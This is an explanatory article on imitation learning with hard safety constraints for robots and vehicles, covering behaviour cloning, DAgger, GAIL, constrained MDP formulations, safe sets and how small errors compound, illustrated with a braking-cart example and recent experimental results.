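# Imitation learning under hard safety constraints, in training and in execution

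## What is imitation learning with hard safety constraints?

Imitation learning trains a machine, usually a robot or a vehicle, from recordings of someone who already does the task well. Engineers use it where they cannot write a good controller by hand. For example, no one knows how to write rules that turn camera images into the joint movements a robot arm needs to clear a table, but a person can steer the arm through the job a few dozen times while a computer records it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) contrasts imitation learning with reinforcement learning, the other common alternative to hand design, in which the machine tries actions and receives a score for them.

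Some tasks also carry conditions that the machine must not break. A surgical robot must stay clear of an artery, and a factory arm must not strike the worker next to it. Such a condition is a *hard constraint* if it must hold at every step of every run and cannot be traded for speed or success. Imitation learning with hard safety constraints aims to copy a demonstrator's skill without breaking any of these constraints. In the most demanding version, the constraints must also hold while the machine is still learning.

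### Basic terms

A cart is driving along a straight track towards a wall. It can brake at 2 metres per second squared at most, and it must never touch the wall. It should stop close to the wall without wasting time. A human driver has demonstrated this task many times, always safely.

The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For the cart, this is its distance from the wall and its speed. The *action* is what the controller chooses at each step, which for the cart is how hard to accelerate or brake. The *dynamics* are the rule that leads from one state and action to the next state. The standard notation is a probability, P(s′ | s, a), because the same command can have slightly different effects on a real track. Real robots often have only observations that leave out part of the state, such as a camera image that doesn't show an object's weight.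 We initially assume that the cart measures its distance and speed exactly.

A *policy* is the rule that maps the state to an action. In current work it is nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters. Some policies return a single action, while others return a probability distribution, commonly a bell curve centred on the most likely action, from which the machine draws at random. A bell curve gives every acceleration some probability, including unsafe ones such as full throttle in front of the wall, unless another component excludes them.

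A *trajectory* is the alternating sequence of states and actions in one complete run. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that the demonstrator produced. A human demonstrator usually does this by teleoperation, driving the cart with a joystick while the computer stores each state and the action the person chose in it. The demonstrator can also be a scripted program or an already trained policy.

*Reward* and *cost* are both numbers assigned to single steps. The reward measures progress on the task, for instance by subtracting a little for every second before the cart arrives. The cost measures harm, and is 1 whenever the cart touches the wall and 0 otherwise. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, distinguish the two and point out that they can conflict. For example, rewarding the cart for arriving early encourages it to brake late,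 which risks touching the wall. The human driver's recordings show well-timed stops, but they contain no costs and no record of what the driver was avoiding.

### Three ways to imitate

The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action from each recorded state. Suppose the human, 3 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, braked at 1 metre per second squared, and the network proposes 0.8. The training program squares the difference, averages such errors over a batch of recorded steps, and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the average. It repeats this many thousands of times. The unfinished policy never acts on the real system, because the human did all the driving before training began. Behaviour cloning "requires no environment interaction at all" (Ho and Ermon, 2016, *Generative Adversarial Imitation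 Learning*), but this also means that nobody sees how the policy drives the cart until execution.

A cloned policy will sooner or later make a small error and reach a state that the human never visited, so the recordings don't show what to do there. *Interactive imitation* fills that gap by asking the demonstrator for the correct action in the states the policy reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced its best-known form, DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Training starts with behaviour cloning on a first set of demonstrations. The resulting policy then controls the system for a run, and the demonstrator supplies the correct action for every state it passes through. DAgger adds these state-action pairs to the old data, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats the cycle.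 The unfinished policy has to act on the real system because the method learns from its mistakes. In the plain form of DAgger, the demonstrator's answers are added to the dataset but don't control the system during the run. If the policy brings the cart to within a metre of the wall at 3 metres per second, the human can enter "brake fully" as the correct action for that state, but the cart still hits the wall.

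DAgger can optionally share control between the demonstrator and the policy. A random draw at each step decides which one acts, and the demonstrator's share shrinks from round to round. Santana presents this as a safety measure, and it should make early crashes rarer. It cannot rule them out, because the draw ignores the state, so the demonstrator is as likely to be driving 10 metres from the wall as half a metre from it. Ross and colleagues found that the version without sharing, in which the demonstrator drives only in the first round, often performed best. Their driving and jumping tests used two video games, a kart race and *Super Mario Bros.*, where a crash leads to a restart.

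*Adversarial imitation* needs the demonstrator only for the initial recordings, and the policy then learns by practice. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, trains the policy network alongside a classifier network that estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the demonstrator. In each round, the policy drives a number of runs, and the classifier trains to distinguish them from the recorded ones. The policy then improves by reinforcement learning, with a reward that increases with D. In the form Santana gives, the reward is −ln(1 − D), so a step with D = 0.9 receives about 2.3 and a step with D = 0.3 about 0.36. Training has reached its goal when the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's runs from the demonstrator's.

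GAIL needs few demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid that had to run forward, it matched the demonstrator with every size of dataset that Ho and Ermon tried, while behaviour cloning never got past 60 per cent of the demonstrator's performance. But GAIL needed about as many trial steps as it had taken to train the demonstrator by reinforcement learning, and it finds better actions by exploring at random, so the unfinished policy acts throughout training. The cart would eventually learn that positions at the wall earn little, since the human was never there, but only by going there itself. Ho and Ermon worked in simulation, where this does no damage, but Santana calls the same trial and error "potentially risky on physical systems".

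How much the risk matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot in a position from which it cannot continue its original plan. They therefore define safety as keeping risks within stated limits "during learning and operation".

### The problem and its four parts

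Papadopoulos and Vouros posed the strict form of this problem at the end of their 2025 paper. Their algorithm, SCOPIL, learns from demonstrations to violate constraints rarely, but it still sometimes violates them. They left to future work the extension to "hard constraints that the method must adhere to during training and execution". Their next paper, *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), does not solve this problem, because its method still balances reward against safety in expectation and its policy still learns partly from its own runs.

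A hard constraint must never be violated, which is much harder to achieve than making violations rare. The standard model of safe learning, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), sets a budget for the expected total cost of a run. If a collision ends the cart's run and has a cost of 1, a budget of 0.01 permits an average of one collision per hundred runs. A cart that makes 200 trips a day can then hit the wall twice a day on average and still be within its budget. This kind of budget is sensible for some quantities, such as electricity, where a robot can use too much one day and make up for it the next.

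A limit on the average number of violations does not protect each person from injury. Papadopoulos and Vouros name robotic surgery, traffic management and driving among the uses they have in mind. In surgery, ninety-nine successful operations do not help the hundredth patient, whose artery the robot cut. In traffic, a violation rate of one in ten thousand trips produces a hundred violations a day if there are a million daily trips. An average also doesn't show where the failures fall, which matters when robots work beside people. A robot arm could stay within its limit by moving flawlessly in an empty hall and striking anyone who kneels down to pick up a screw. The person kneeling needs an assurance about the movement the arm is making at that moment. In *RAIL*, Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024) make the same point, that in some settings it is unacceptable to set safety by tuning a trade-off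 against performance.

The sentence about future work contains four separate requirements: the designers know the constraint, the policy obeys it in execution, the policy obeys it in training, and the policy still completes the task. It helps to distinguish them because a method that meets only two or three can look like a solution.

The cart's constraint is easy to know, since the distance only has to stay above zero. Constraints are much harder to know in the setting that Papadopoulos and Vouros chose, where the demonstrator respects them without stating them. In their 2026 paper, they also observe that experts often cannot put their constraints into words, because these are part of their skill. Ravindran and co-authors propose an algorithm that learns from recordings of undesirable behaviour, because accurate safety costs are difficult to specify. But a guarantee that a condition always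 holds needs some statement of the condition to check against, and imitation was appealing because nobody had to write one.

Good demonstrations do not ensure that a learned policy will satisfy safety constraints during execution. Jung and colleagues tested strong imitation policies on moving through a maze, handling objects in clutter, and carrying a bottle past wine glasses with a real robot arm. Without an added safety mechanism, the policies collided in 5 to 35 per cent of runs.

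What it takes to obey the constraints during training depends heavily on the method. Behaviour cloning requires almost nothing extra, provided the human drives safely while recording, because the policy does not control the machine until training is over. DAgger and GAIL, in their original forms, do not ensure obedience during training at all. Training in a simulator avoids physical damage, but safety on the real machine then depends on how well the simulator matches it, and any further training on that machine raises the original problem again. Recent work often accepts less than strict obedience. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, October 2026) describes a method for autonomous racing in which violations vanish over the course of training, at a rate set by an adjustable weight. This may well produce a good final policy, but a constraint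 that is satisfied only gradually is not a hard constraint during training.

The last demand, that the task still gets done, rules out policies that stay safe by doing nothing. A cart with its brakes locked never touches the wall, in training or afterwards, but it is useless. Jung and colleagues therefore count only safely completed tasks as performance. Using this measure, they found that some of their best policies had scored well because they frequently violated the constraint. When they enforced the constraint strictly, collisions fell to zero and those policies lost a significant part of their performance. To the researchers' surprise, some of the weaker policies completed more tasks safely than before.

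## What separates a hard constraint from a soft one?

Researchers often use the word "safe" for requirements that range from mildly discouraging accidents to guaranteeing against them. These requirements differ in what they allow to happen in a single run. In the formulas below, r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t, Σ is a sum over the steps of a run, E is the average over all the runs that a policy could produce, and P is the probability of an event in such a run.

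### From a penalty to a guarantee

The mildest form is a *penalty*. The designer multiplies the cost by a weight λ, subtracts it from the reward, and trains the policy to maximise

E[Σ r_t] − λ · E[Σ c_t].

A fixed penalty weight λ sets no limit on the risk of a collision. If the cart earns 1 for every second it saves and λ is 50, the best policy brakes later whenever that saves a second and adds less than 2 percentage points to the risk of a collision. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed weight does not in general lead to the same policy as an explicit limit.

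A CMDP does have a limit, its budget d. Written out in full, the task is to

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d.

The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1 and gives later steps less weight. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of constraint and explain that this one is popular because the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so existing algorithms can handle both.

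Discounting suits rewards better than accidents, because a late collision does as much damage as an early one. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 has a weight of 0.37, and one at step 500 has a weight of 0.0066. A policy that is certain to hit the wall at step 500 therefore stays within a budget of 0.01. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) relates discounting to runs of random length, where each run has a 1 per cent chance of ending after every step and 0.37 is the probability that it is still going at step 100. That interpretation doesn't fit the cart, because its trips don't end at random.

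A limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) replaces the average over all runs with an average over only the worst ones, for example the worst 5 per cent. If C is the total cost of a run and α the share of runs that count as worst, the requirement is

CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, where CVaR_α(C) = min over z of { z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / α }.

The minimising z is the cost that separates the worst runs from the rest. A *chance constraint* ignores the size of the harm and limits how often any occurs. If X is the set of states that satisfy the constraint, it requires

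P(s_t is in X at every step t) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is that the constraint holds at every step of a run. Limiting the chance of violation to 1 per cent at each step separately would be much weaker, since over 100 independent steps it allows a violation in 63 per cent of runs.

Suppose that a light bump costs 1 and a hard crash costs 10. One cart crashes hard in 1 per cent of its runs, and another bumps the wall lightly in 10 per cent. Both have an expected cost of 0.1, but the other tests separate them:

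| Requirement | Hard crash in 1% of runs | Light bump in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.1 | 0.1, passes | 0.1, passes |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of runs at most 1.5 | 2, fails | 1, passes |
| Violation in at most 5% of runs | 1%, passes | 10%, fails |
| No violation in any run | fails | fails |

The tail limit and the chance constraint rank the carts in opposite orders, so neither is simply the stricter version of the other.

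A budget can replace a chance constraint if every step outside X counts as 1 against it, without discounting. The probability of at least one violating step is never larger than the expected number of violating steps, so a budget of δ on that number also keeps the probability at or below δ. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, train a drone controller this way. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the two formulations are not equivalent, because a chance constraint of δ doesn't guarantee that the expected number stays within δ. For example, a drone might leave its permitted area in 1 per cent of flights and stay outside for 50 steps each time. This meets a 1 per cent chance constraint, but the expected number of violating steps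 per flight is 0.5. To meet a budget of 0.01, the drone could leave the area in at most 1 flight in 5,000.

The next requirement is satisfaction *with probability one*, or "almost surely":

P(s_t is in X at every step t) = 1.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a small problem to show how a hard constraint differs from a limit on expected damage. At each step the agent can go left, which earns 1 and does 1 unit of damage, or go right, after which it does no more damage. If total damage must stay at or below 5 with probability one, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only expected damage must stay at or below 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step until it goes right. Both policies earn 5 on average, but under the second, damage exceeds 5 in about a third of runs and reaches 20 or more in about one run in forty.

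Probability-one constraints can be impossible to meet when disturbances have no upper limit. Stopping from speed v with deceleration b takes v²/(2b) metres. Suppose the cart's full braking power varies from run to run along a bell curve around 2 metres per second squared, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At 4 metres per second, it must start braking about 4.5 metres before the wall for a collision risk of 1 per cent, and about 5.2 metres for a risk of one in a million. No distance brings the risk to zero, because the bell curve has no lower end. Rabiei and colleagues note that for this reason a guarantee over unlimited time is generally impossible unless the noise is bounded, so they settle for a high probability over a limited time.

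The strictest requirement drops probabilities altogether. It names a bounded set W of possible disturbances, such as gusts of wind or a slippery track, and demands that

s_t is in X at every step t, for every sequence of disturbances in W.

For instance, if the braking power never falls below 1.6, the cart is safe when it starts braking 5 metres before the wall. This *robust* form doesn't depend on how often each disturbance occurs, which engineers rarely know precisely. It also covers disturbances that respond to the machine, such as a driver who reacts badly to being overtaken.

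Only the probability-one and robust requirements are hard constraints. Authors don't always use the term this way. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) calls an algorithm safe if every policy it uses during training keeps its expected cost within the limit. This is a demanding condition on training, but the cost of a single run can still exceed the limit.

### A budget of zero

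In principle, setting a CMDP's budget to zero makes its constraint hard. Suppose a policy violates the constraint at step t with probability p, at a cost of 1. This adds p · γ^t to the expected total cost, and no other step can cancel it because costs are never negative. The total can therefore be zero only if p is zero at every step, so the policy must be safe with probability one. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, use this argument to apply standard CMDP algorithms to hard constraints. A tail limit of zero and a chance constraint with δ = 0 reduce to the same requirement.

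The argument is correct, but it does not make the problem much easier to solve. Many CMDP algorithms rely on *Slater's condition*, which requires at least one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. A policy with an expected cost of 0.05 meets this condition if the budget is 0.1. If the budget is zero, the policy would need a negative expected cost, which is impossible when costs are never negative.

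The spare room matters because it limits the Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable weight that these algorithms put on the cost. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) gives a short proof that if total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some policy stays below the budget by a margin m, the best multiplier is at most 1/m. This bound is 10 for a margin of 0.1 and 1,000 for a margin of 0.001, and it no longer exists when the margin is zero.

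Sometimes no finite multiplier is large enough to prevent every collision. Suppose the cart gains x units of reward by stopping x metres closer to the wall, but collides with probability x². An algorithm with multiplier λ maximises x − λx², so it chooses x = 1/(2λ), which is above zero for any finite λ. The cart therefore collides in 1 run in 400 with λ = 10, and in 1 run in 40,000 with λ = 100.

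*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that in convex problems, a large enough penalty proportional to the size of the violation reproduces the hard-constrained solution exactly, if a solution exists. But this requires a finite multiplier, which may not exist when the budget is zero.

A budget of zero also makes the multiplier hard to train. Algorithms typically raise the multiplier when the measured cost is above the budget and lower it when the cost is below. Because the cost can't fall below zero, a multiplier with a zero budget can rise but never fall. Wagner and colleagues observe that the result then depends heavily on the starting value, since a low one can leave the policy unsafe and a high one can make it permanently overcautious. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), which gives every state its own multiplier, finds that the multiplier grows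 without limit in states where the constraint can't be met. Designers often tighten a limit slightly to leave room for error, but they can't do so here because no policy can meet a budget below zero. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) shows that tightening a problem until it has no solution makes the multiplier infinite.

Testing cannot confirm a failure rate of zero either. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a failure. After 10,000 clean runs, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At the cart's 200 trips a day, that rate would still allow about 22 collisions a year. Learning from a fixed set of recordings has a related limit. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) shows that no such algorithm can ensure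 zero violation unless Slater's condition holds. Its method aims for a cost slightly below the budget so that estimation errors don't push it over, which again requires a margin.

Wagner and colleagues tested the shortcut on simulated robots from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark by setting the budget to zero, rather than the more usual 25, for ten existing algorithms and their own, SB-TRPO. Several algorithms were almost perfectly safe on the easier tasks. On two harder tasks, which required a robot to reach goals among hazards, the safest algorithm completed 88 and 89 per cent of runs without a violation, but its average reward was negative. SB-TRPO earned positive rewards but violated the constraint in about a third of runs. An idealised version of SB-TRPO provably converges to zero cost in problems with finitely many states and actions. The researchers suggest that rare cost signals and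 noisy estimates explain part of the gap between this guarantee and their results. Their policies also drew actions from a bell curve, which rules out exactly zero cost wherever an unlucky draw can cause a violation. The researchers recommend adding a safeguard during operation.

### Safe states and safe actions

Even if a designer could enforce a limit of exactly zero, they would still need to know which actions to forbid. The requirements above mostly describe states, but a policy chooses actions, and the harm often comes well after the action that made it unavoidable.

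At 4 metres per second, the cart needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. If it is 3 metres from the wall at that speed, no action can prevent a collision. Even with full braking, it will reach the wall one second later, still moving at 2 metres per second. Until then, it has violated nothing and its cost stays at zero.

The *safe set* leaves out such states. It contains only the states from which some sequence of available actions keeps the constraint satisfied for ever. Cao and Borrelli write it as the largest set K within X such that

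K = { x : some available action u leads from x to a state in K }.

For the cart moving towards the wall, K contains the states in which

distance ≥ speed² / 4.

A cart exactly on this boundary stops with no distance left before the wall, so a careful designer would measure from a line slightly in front of the wall.

The definition of K refers to K itself, but a computer can find the set by elimination. It starts with all states that satisfy the constraint, removes those from which every action leads outside the set, and repeats this with the smaller set until there are no more states to remove. With half-second steps, the first pass removes the state "0 metres, 2 metres per second", since even full braking takes the cart past the wall. The second pass removes "1.25 metres, 3 metres per second", because full braking leads from there to the state just removed. The third removes "3 metres, 4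 metres per second", from which full braking leads to the state removed in the second pass. As the steps get shorter, the remaining set approaches the set of states that satisfy the formula.

A *safe action* is one that leaves the system inside the safe set. Suppose the controller chooses a new action every tenth of a second and the cart is moving at 4 metres per second. At 10 metres from the wall, the cart can safely brake, coast or accelerate. At 4.2 metres, it must brake at about 1 metre per second squared or harder. At 4 metres, the only safe action is full braking.

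In *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, Geiger and Straehle (2022) extend this definition to traffic, where other drivers also affect what happens. They call an action safe if there is some way of driving afterwards that avoids a collision whatever the others do. To check an action, they assume the best continuation and the worst behaviour by the other drivers, then evaluate the most dangerous moment that results. This method takes the maximum over time, whereas a CMDP adds up costs, so many safe steps cannot offset a dangerous one.

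Geiger and Straehle also explain that to meet the hard constraint, a policy must take only safe actions in every state it reaches, because after an unsafe action, by definition, no continuation is certain to satisfy the constraint. This is true even if nobody has computed the safe set. An engineer needs that set, or a substitute for it, to prove that the policy takes only safe actions.

Many papers use "safe set" for X, the states that satisfy the constraint at the moment, which can cause confusion. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) uses the term this way and contrasts the safe set with a "feasible set" of states from which a particular policy stays safe. The feasible set can be much smaller than K. When the cart is 5 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second, it is inside K because it can still stop. A policy that always brakes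 at 1 metre per second squared would need 8 metres to stop, so the cart would hit the wall.

### What the guarantee depends on

A short formula describes the cart's safe set, but most machines are more complex. Schoellig and colleagues describe methods that compute the set on a grid of states, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, the cart's grid has 10,000 cells. An arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, would need 10^28 cells. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calls the full set difficult to compute for nonlinear systems with limited actuators.

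Engineers therefore often use a smaller set of safe states that they can verify. The cart could keep a distance of at least speed²/2, which it can maintain by braking at half power. This rules out collisions just as reliably, but at 4 metres per second the cart has to stay 8 metres from the wall when 4 metres would be enough. The controller can instead keep a backup plan by checking before each action that an emergency stop would still work afterwards. This requires calculating one trajectory rather than mapping all safe states.

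Each of these guarantees holds only under its assumptions. Cao and Borrelli give three conditions for a system to stay safe: it starts inside the safe set, the policy takes a safe action in every state it visits, and the model of the dynamics and constraints is valid. Training on recorded states does not ensure the second condition, because the policy may visit states that were not recorded.

The third condition can fail without any visible change in the policy. If the track is wet and the brakes deliver only 1.6 metres per second squared, a cart 4.5 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second is inside the calculated safe set, yet it will hit the wall at about 1.3 metres per second. Rabiei and colleagues study this problem for a drone whose policy was trained in a simplified model. The model assumes that the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly, but a real drone needs time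 to tilt. The researchers prove an upper bound on how much the probability of staying safe can fall as a result. The bound grows with the initial tilt error, the slowness of the tilt controller and the total change in the commanded tilt. A policy with no violations in the simplified model may therefore still cause some on the real drone.

A robust guarantee covers such errors if the set W includes them, but a larger W leaves fewer safe states. Allowing for a wet track raises the cart's stopping distance at 4 metres per second from 4 metres to 5. If W also includes complete brake failure, the cart is safe only when standing still or moving away from the wall.

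## Why does copying a safe demonstrator not give a safe policy?

A policy trained only on safe runs of the cart can still drive into the wall. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy π that minimises

E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from the states the demonstrator visited,

where ℓ(s, π) is the size of the policy's error in state s. The hard constraint requires that

s_t is in X at every step t, in every run that π itself drives.

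The training objective is an average, so a rare large error barely changes it. Suppose the policy coasts on one recorded step in 10,000 where the human braked fully. The error on that step is 2 metres per second squared, which adds 0.0004 to the mean squared error, as much as an error of 0.02 on every step. But if the cart is 4.2 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second, coasting for a tenth of a second before braking fully makes it hit the wall at about 0.9 metres per second.

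The objective also measures errors only in states the demonstrator visited, but the policy must satisfy the constraint in every state it reaches. The two sets of states differ because each action the policy takes affects which states it reaches next. Researchers call this difference *distribution shift*.

### How errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves how much damage this can do. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each step have a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator's, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

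Imagine that the policy and the demonstrator drive two identical carts from the same starting point, with the same disturbances. While they choose the same actions, both carts pass through the same states, so the error rate measured in training still applies to the policy. If ε_t is the error rate at step t, the chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most ε_t. After that, the policy may be in a state that no recording covers, and in the worst case it pays a cost of 1 on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The rates ε_t add up to Tε, so the expected extra cost is at most

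Σ ε_t · T = T²ε.

For a run of 1,000 steps and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the bound is 100 costly steps per run. If each error affected only one step, it would be 0.1. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost does grow with the square of the run length T.

A single violating step breaks a hard constraint. By the same argument, the probability of any violation is at most Tε, or 10 per cent in this example, because a run without disagreements is exactly as safe as the demonstrator's. This bound is zero only if ε is zero.

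Safe demonstrations make it especially hard for a policy to recover after it first disagrees with the demonstrator. Suppose the human always starts braking 9 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and stops with a metre to spare. The policy starts braking late, so the cart is still moving at 4 metres per second when it is 4.2 metres from the wall. This state is inside the safe set, since full braking would stop the cart in 4 metres. But the human never braked fully in any recording, and braked at 1 metre per second squared in the most similar recorded states. A network that treats similar states similarly will probably do the same, and the cart will hit the wall at about 2.8 metres per second. A more careful demonstrator would leave even less data about such emergencies.

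Ross and colleagues saw this effect in their kart race, on a track floating in space. Recording more human laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover. In their *Super Mario Bros.* test, the demonstrator always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy often got stuck right in front of one.

Interactive imitation adds the missing situations to the training data. Ross and colleagues prove that if a policy has error rate ε in the states it visits itself, its extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. When the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. In the kart race, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of DAgger.

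The improvement depends on being able to recover from mistakes. Once the cart has left the safe set, even a perfect driver can't prevent the collision. If a crash ends the task and every remaining step counts as lost, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. Interaction therefore helps the policy stay away from the edge of the safe set, but it doesn't improve the bound for the mistakes that a hard constraint is meant to exclude.

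DAgger's measure of error also does not account for the consequences of a mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that earlier interactive methods neither require nor benefit from information about the consequences of actions. Suppose the human is moving at 4 metres per second and starts braking 4.9 metres before the wall. Braking at 1.7 metres per second squared, the human stops about 20 centimetres short of it. Policies that brake at 1.9 and 1.5 have the same squared error, but the first stops about 70 centimetres short and the second hits the wall at about 1.1 metres per second.

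### When compounding is avoidable

Part of the growth with T comes from the choice of loss. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse the *logarithmic loss*, which is −ln of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. Adding this up over a run gives −ln of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so training fits complete runs rather than separate steps. Suppose there are n demonstrations by a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, and N candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's own. Their results imply that, with confidence 1 − δ,

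P(the policy ever departs from the demonstrator in a run) ≤ 8 ln(N/δ) / n.

The length of the run no longer appears because the two carts behave identically until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether the demonstrator or the policy is driving, so the whole-run error measured on the demonstrator's recordings also applies to the policy's own runs.

With a million candidate policies and 95 per cent confidence, 10,000 demonstrations bound the chance of a departure at about 1.3 per cent. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 135 million. The result also assumes that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as most networks do. If each step has its own policy, ln N grows with T and the bound depends on length again.

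Foster and colleagues also show that this rate is close to the best possible in general. For any n, they construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm loses at least a constant times T/n in expected reward, even if it can query the demonstrator during training. Collecting more demonstrations reduces the error, but no finite number guarantees zero error.

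These bounds count how often the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, which makes sense for pressing buttons but not for steering or braking. A network that should output 1.7 may output 1.7003, and it will almost never match exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves, for a simple case, that a learner given n exact samples of a smooth function can reduce its average error to about 1/n, yet its chance of an exact match remains zero. The earlier bounds are uninformative when ε equals 1, so an analysis of continuous actions has to consider whether small errors grow or fade.

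Simchowitz and colleagues found that they can grow exponentially even in systems that look harmless. They study *stable* systems, in which the effect of a push fades over time, both with the demonstrator in control and with no control at all. For some families of such systems, learning from n demonstrations gives a small error ε_n on the demonstrator's states, but the error in execution is at least proportional to

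1.05^T · ε_n,

until it reaches a fixed ceiling. At this rate, a deviation of 1 millimetre would become 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200, if nothing capped it.

The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot reliably tell apart from the recordings. Each has a demonstrator who keeps it stable, but the actions that stabilise one system destabilise the other. A policy that does nothing would be stable in both but would copy the demonstrators poorly. Any smooth, simple policy that copies well makes errors grow in at least one system. The result applies to every algorithm that learns only from the recordings, including those given the reward.

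This is a worst case, and results in practice are often better. Foster and colleagues trained policies for a simulated two-legged walker, whose actions are continuous, and found that performance did not get worse with longer runs. Simchowitz and colleagues identify several ways around their result, such as knowing the dynamics, using more complex policies, or having demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. However, they prove that if the system may be unstable without the demonstrator's corrections, no algorithm can always avoid exponential growth in error from ordinary demonstrations alone.

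*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives guarantees for two of these methods. In *action chunking*, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the state in between. If the system is stable by itself, small errors then fade before the policy can react badly to them. For systems that need active correction, the second method adds random noise to the demonstrator's actions during some recordings, so that the data show how the demonstrator corrects small deviations. On a simulated running robot, adding noise worked about as well as more complicated interactive methods.

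Both guarantees bound the expected squared distance from the demonstrator's trajectory. This is useful for performance, but an expected distance can be small even if a few runs go badly wrong. Adding noise also disturbs the real machine while the demonstrator is using it, which is a problem near a hard limit.

### A direct test

In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on demonstrations that satisfy the constraints is enough to make a policy satisfy them. They fine-tuned two large pretrained models on a simulated two-armed robot. One was π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The other was Fast-WAM, which also learns to predict future video during training. For each of four tasks, they collected 300 successful demonstrations and recorded the lowest and highest position of each of the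 12 arm joints. They used these values as the limits, so every demonstration obeyed them. They then ran each policy 100 times per task, under conditions like those in the training data.

On average, π0.5 kept all joints within their limits in 51 per cent of steps, and Fast-WAM did so in 23 per cent. When the researchers also set a limit on joint speed, equal to the largest speed in the data, the figures fell to 48 and 20 per cent. The table shows the results for the position limits and how many limits equal zero to three decimal places.

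| Task | Limits at zero, out of 24 | π0.5: steps within limits | π0.5: runs completed | Fast-WAM: steps within limits | Fast-WAM: runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a pot | 5 | 84% | 100% | 15% | 100% |
| Place a shoe | 7 | 20% | 90% | 6% | 93% |
| Hang a mug | 5 | 65% | 21% | 40% | 42% |
| Place an empty cup | 6 | 37% | 90% | 31% | 98% |

These rates are surprisingly low for policies that complete most of their tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute them to errors in fitting the data, errors in generating actions and distribution shift. The zeros in the table suggest how small errors could have such a large effect. Zero is probably a resting position for many of these joints, so a joint that isn't needed may sit exactly on its limit for much of a demonstration. If the policy's output for that joint varies slightly and evenly around zero, it is outside the limit half the time.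 With four such joints varying independently, all four would be within their limits only 6 per cent of the time. Making the errors ten times smaller would not change this, because they would still be centred on the limit.

Setting the limits at the range of a sample explains much less. A new run by the same demonstrator has at most a 1 in 301 chance of exceeding any one limit set by 300 earlier runs. With 24 limits, even a perfect copy of the demonstrator could therefore leave the range in up to 8 per cent of runs, which is far too few to explain violations in half or more of all steps.

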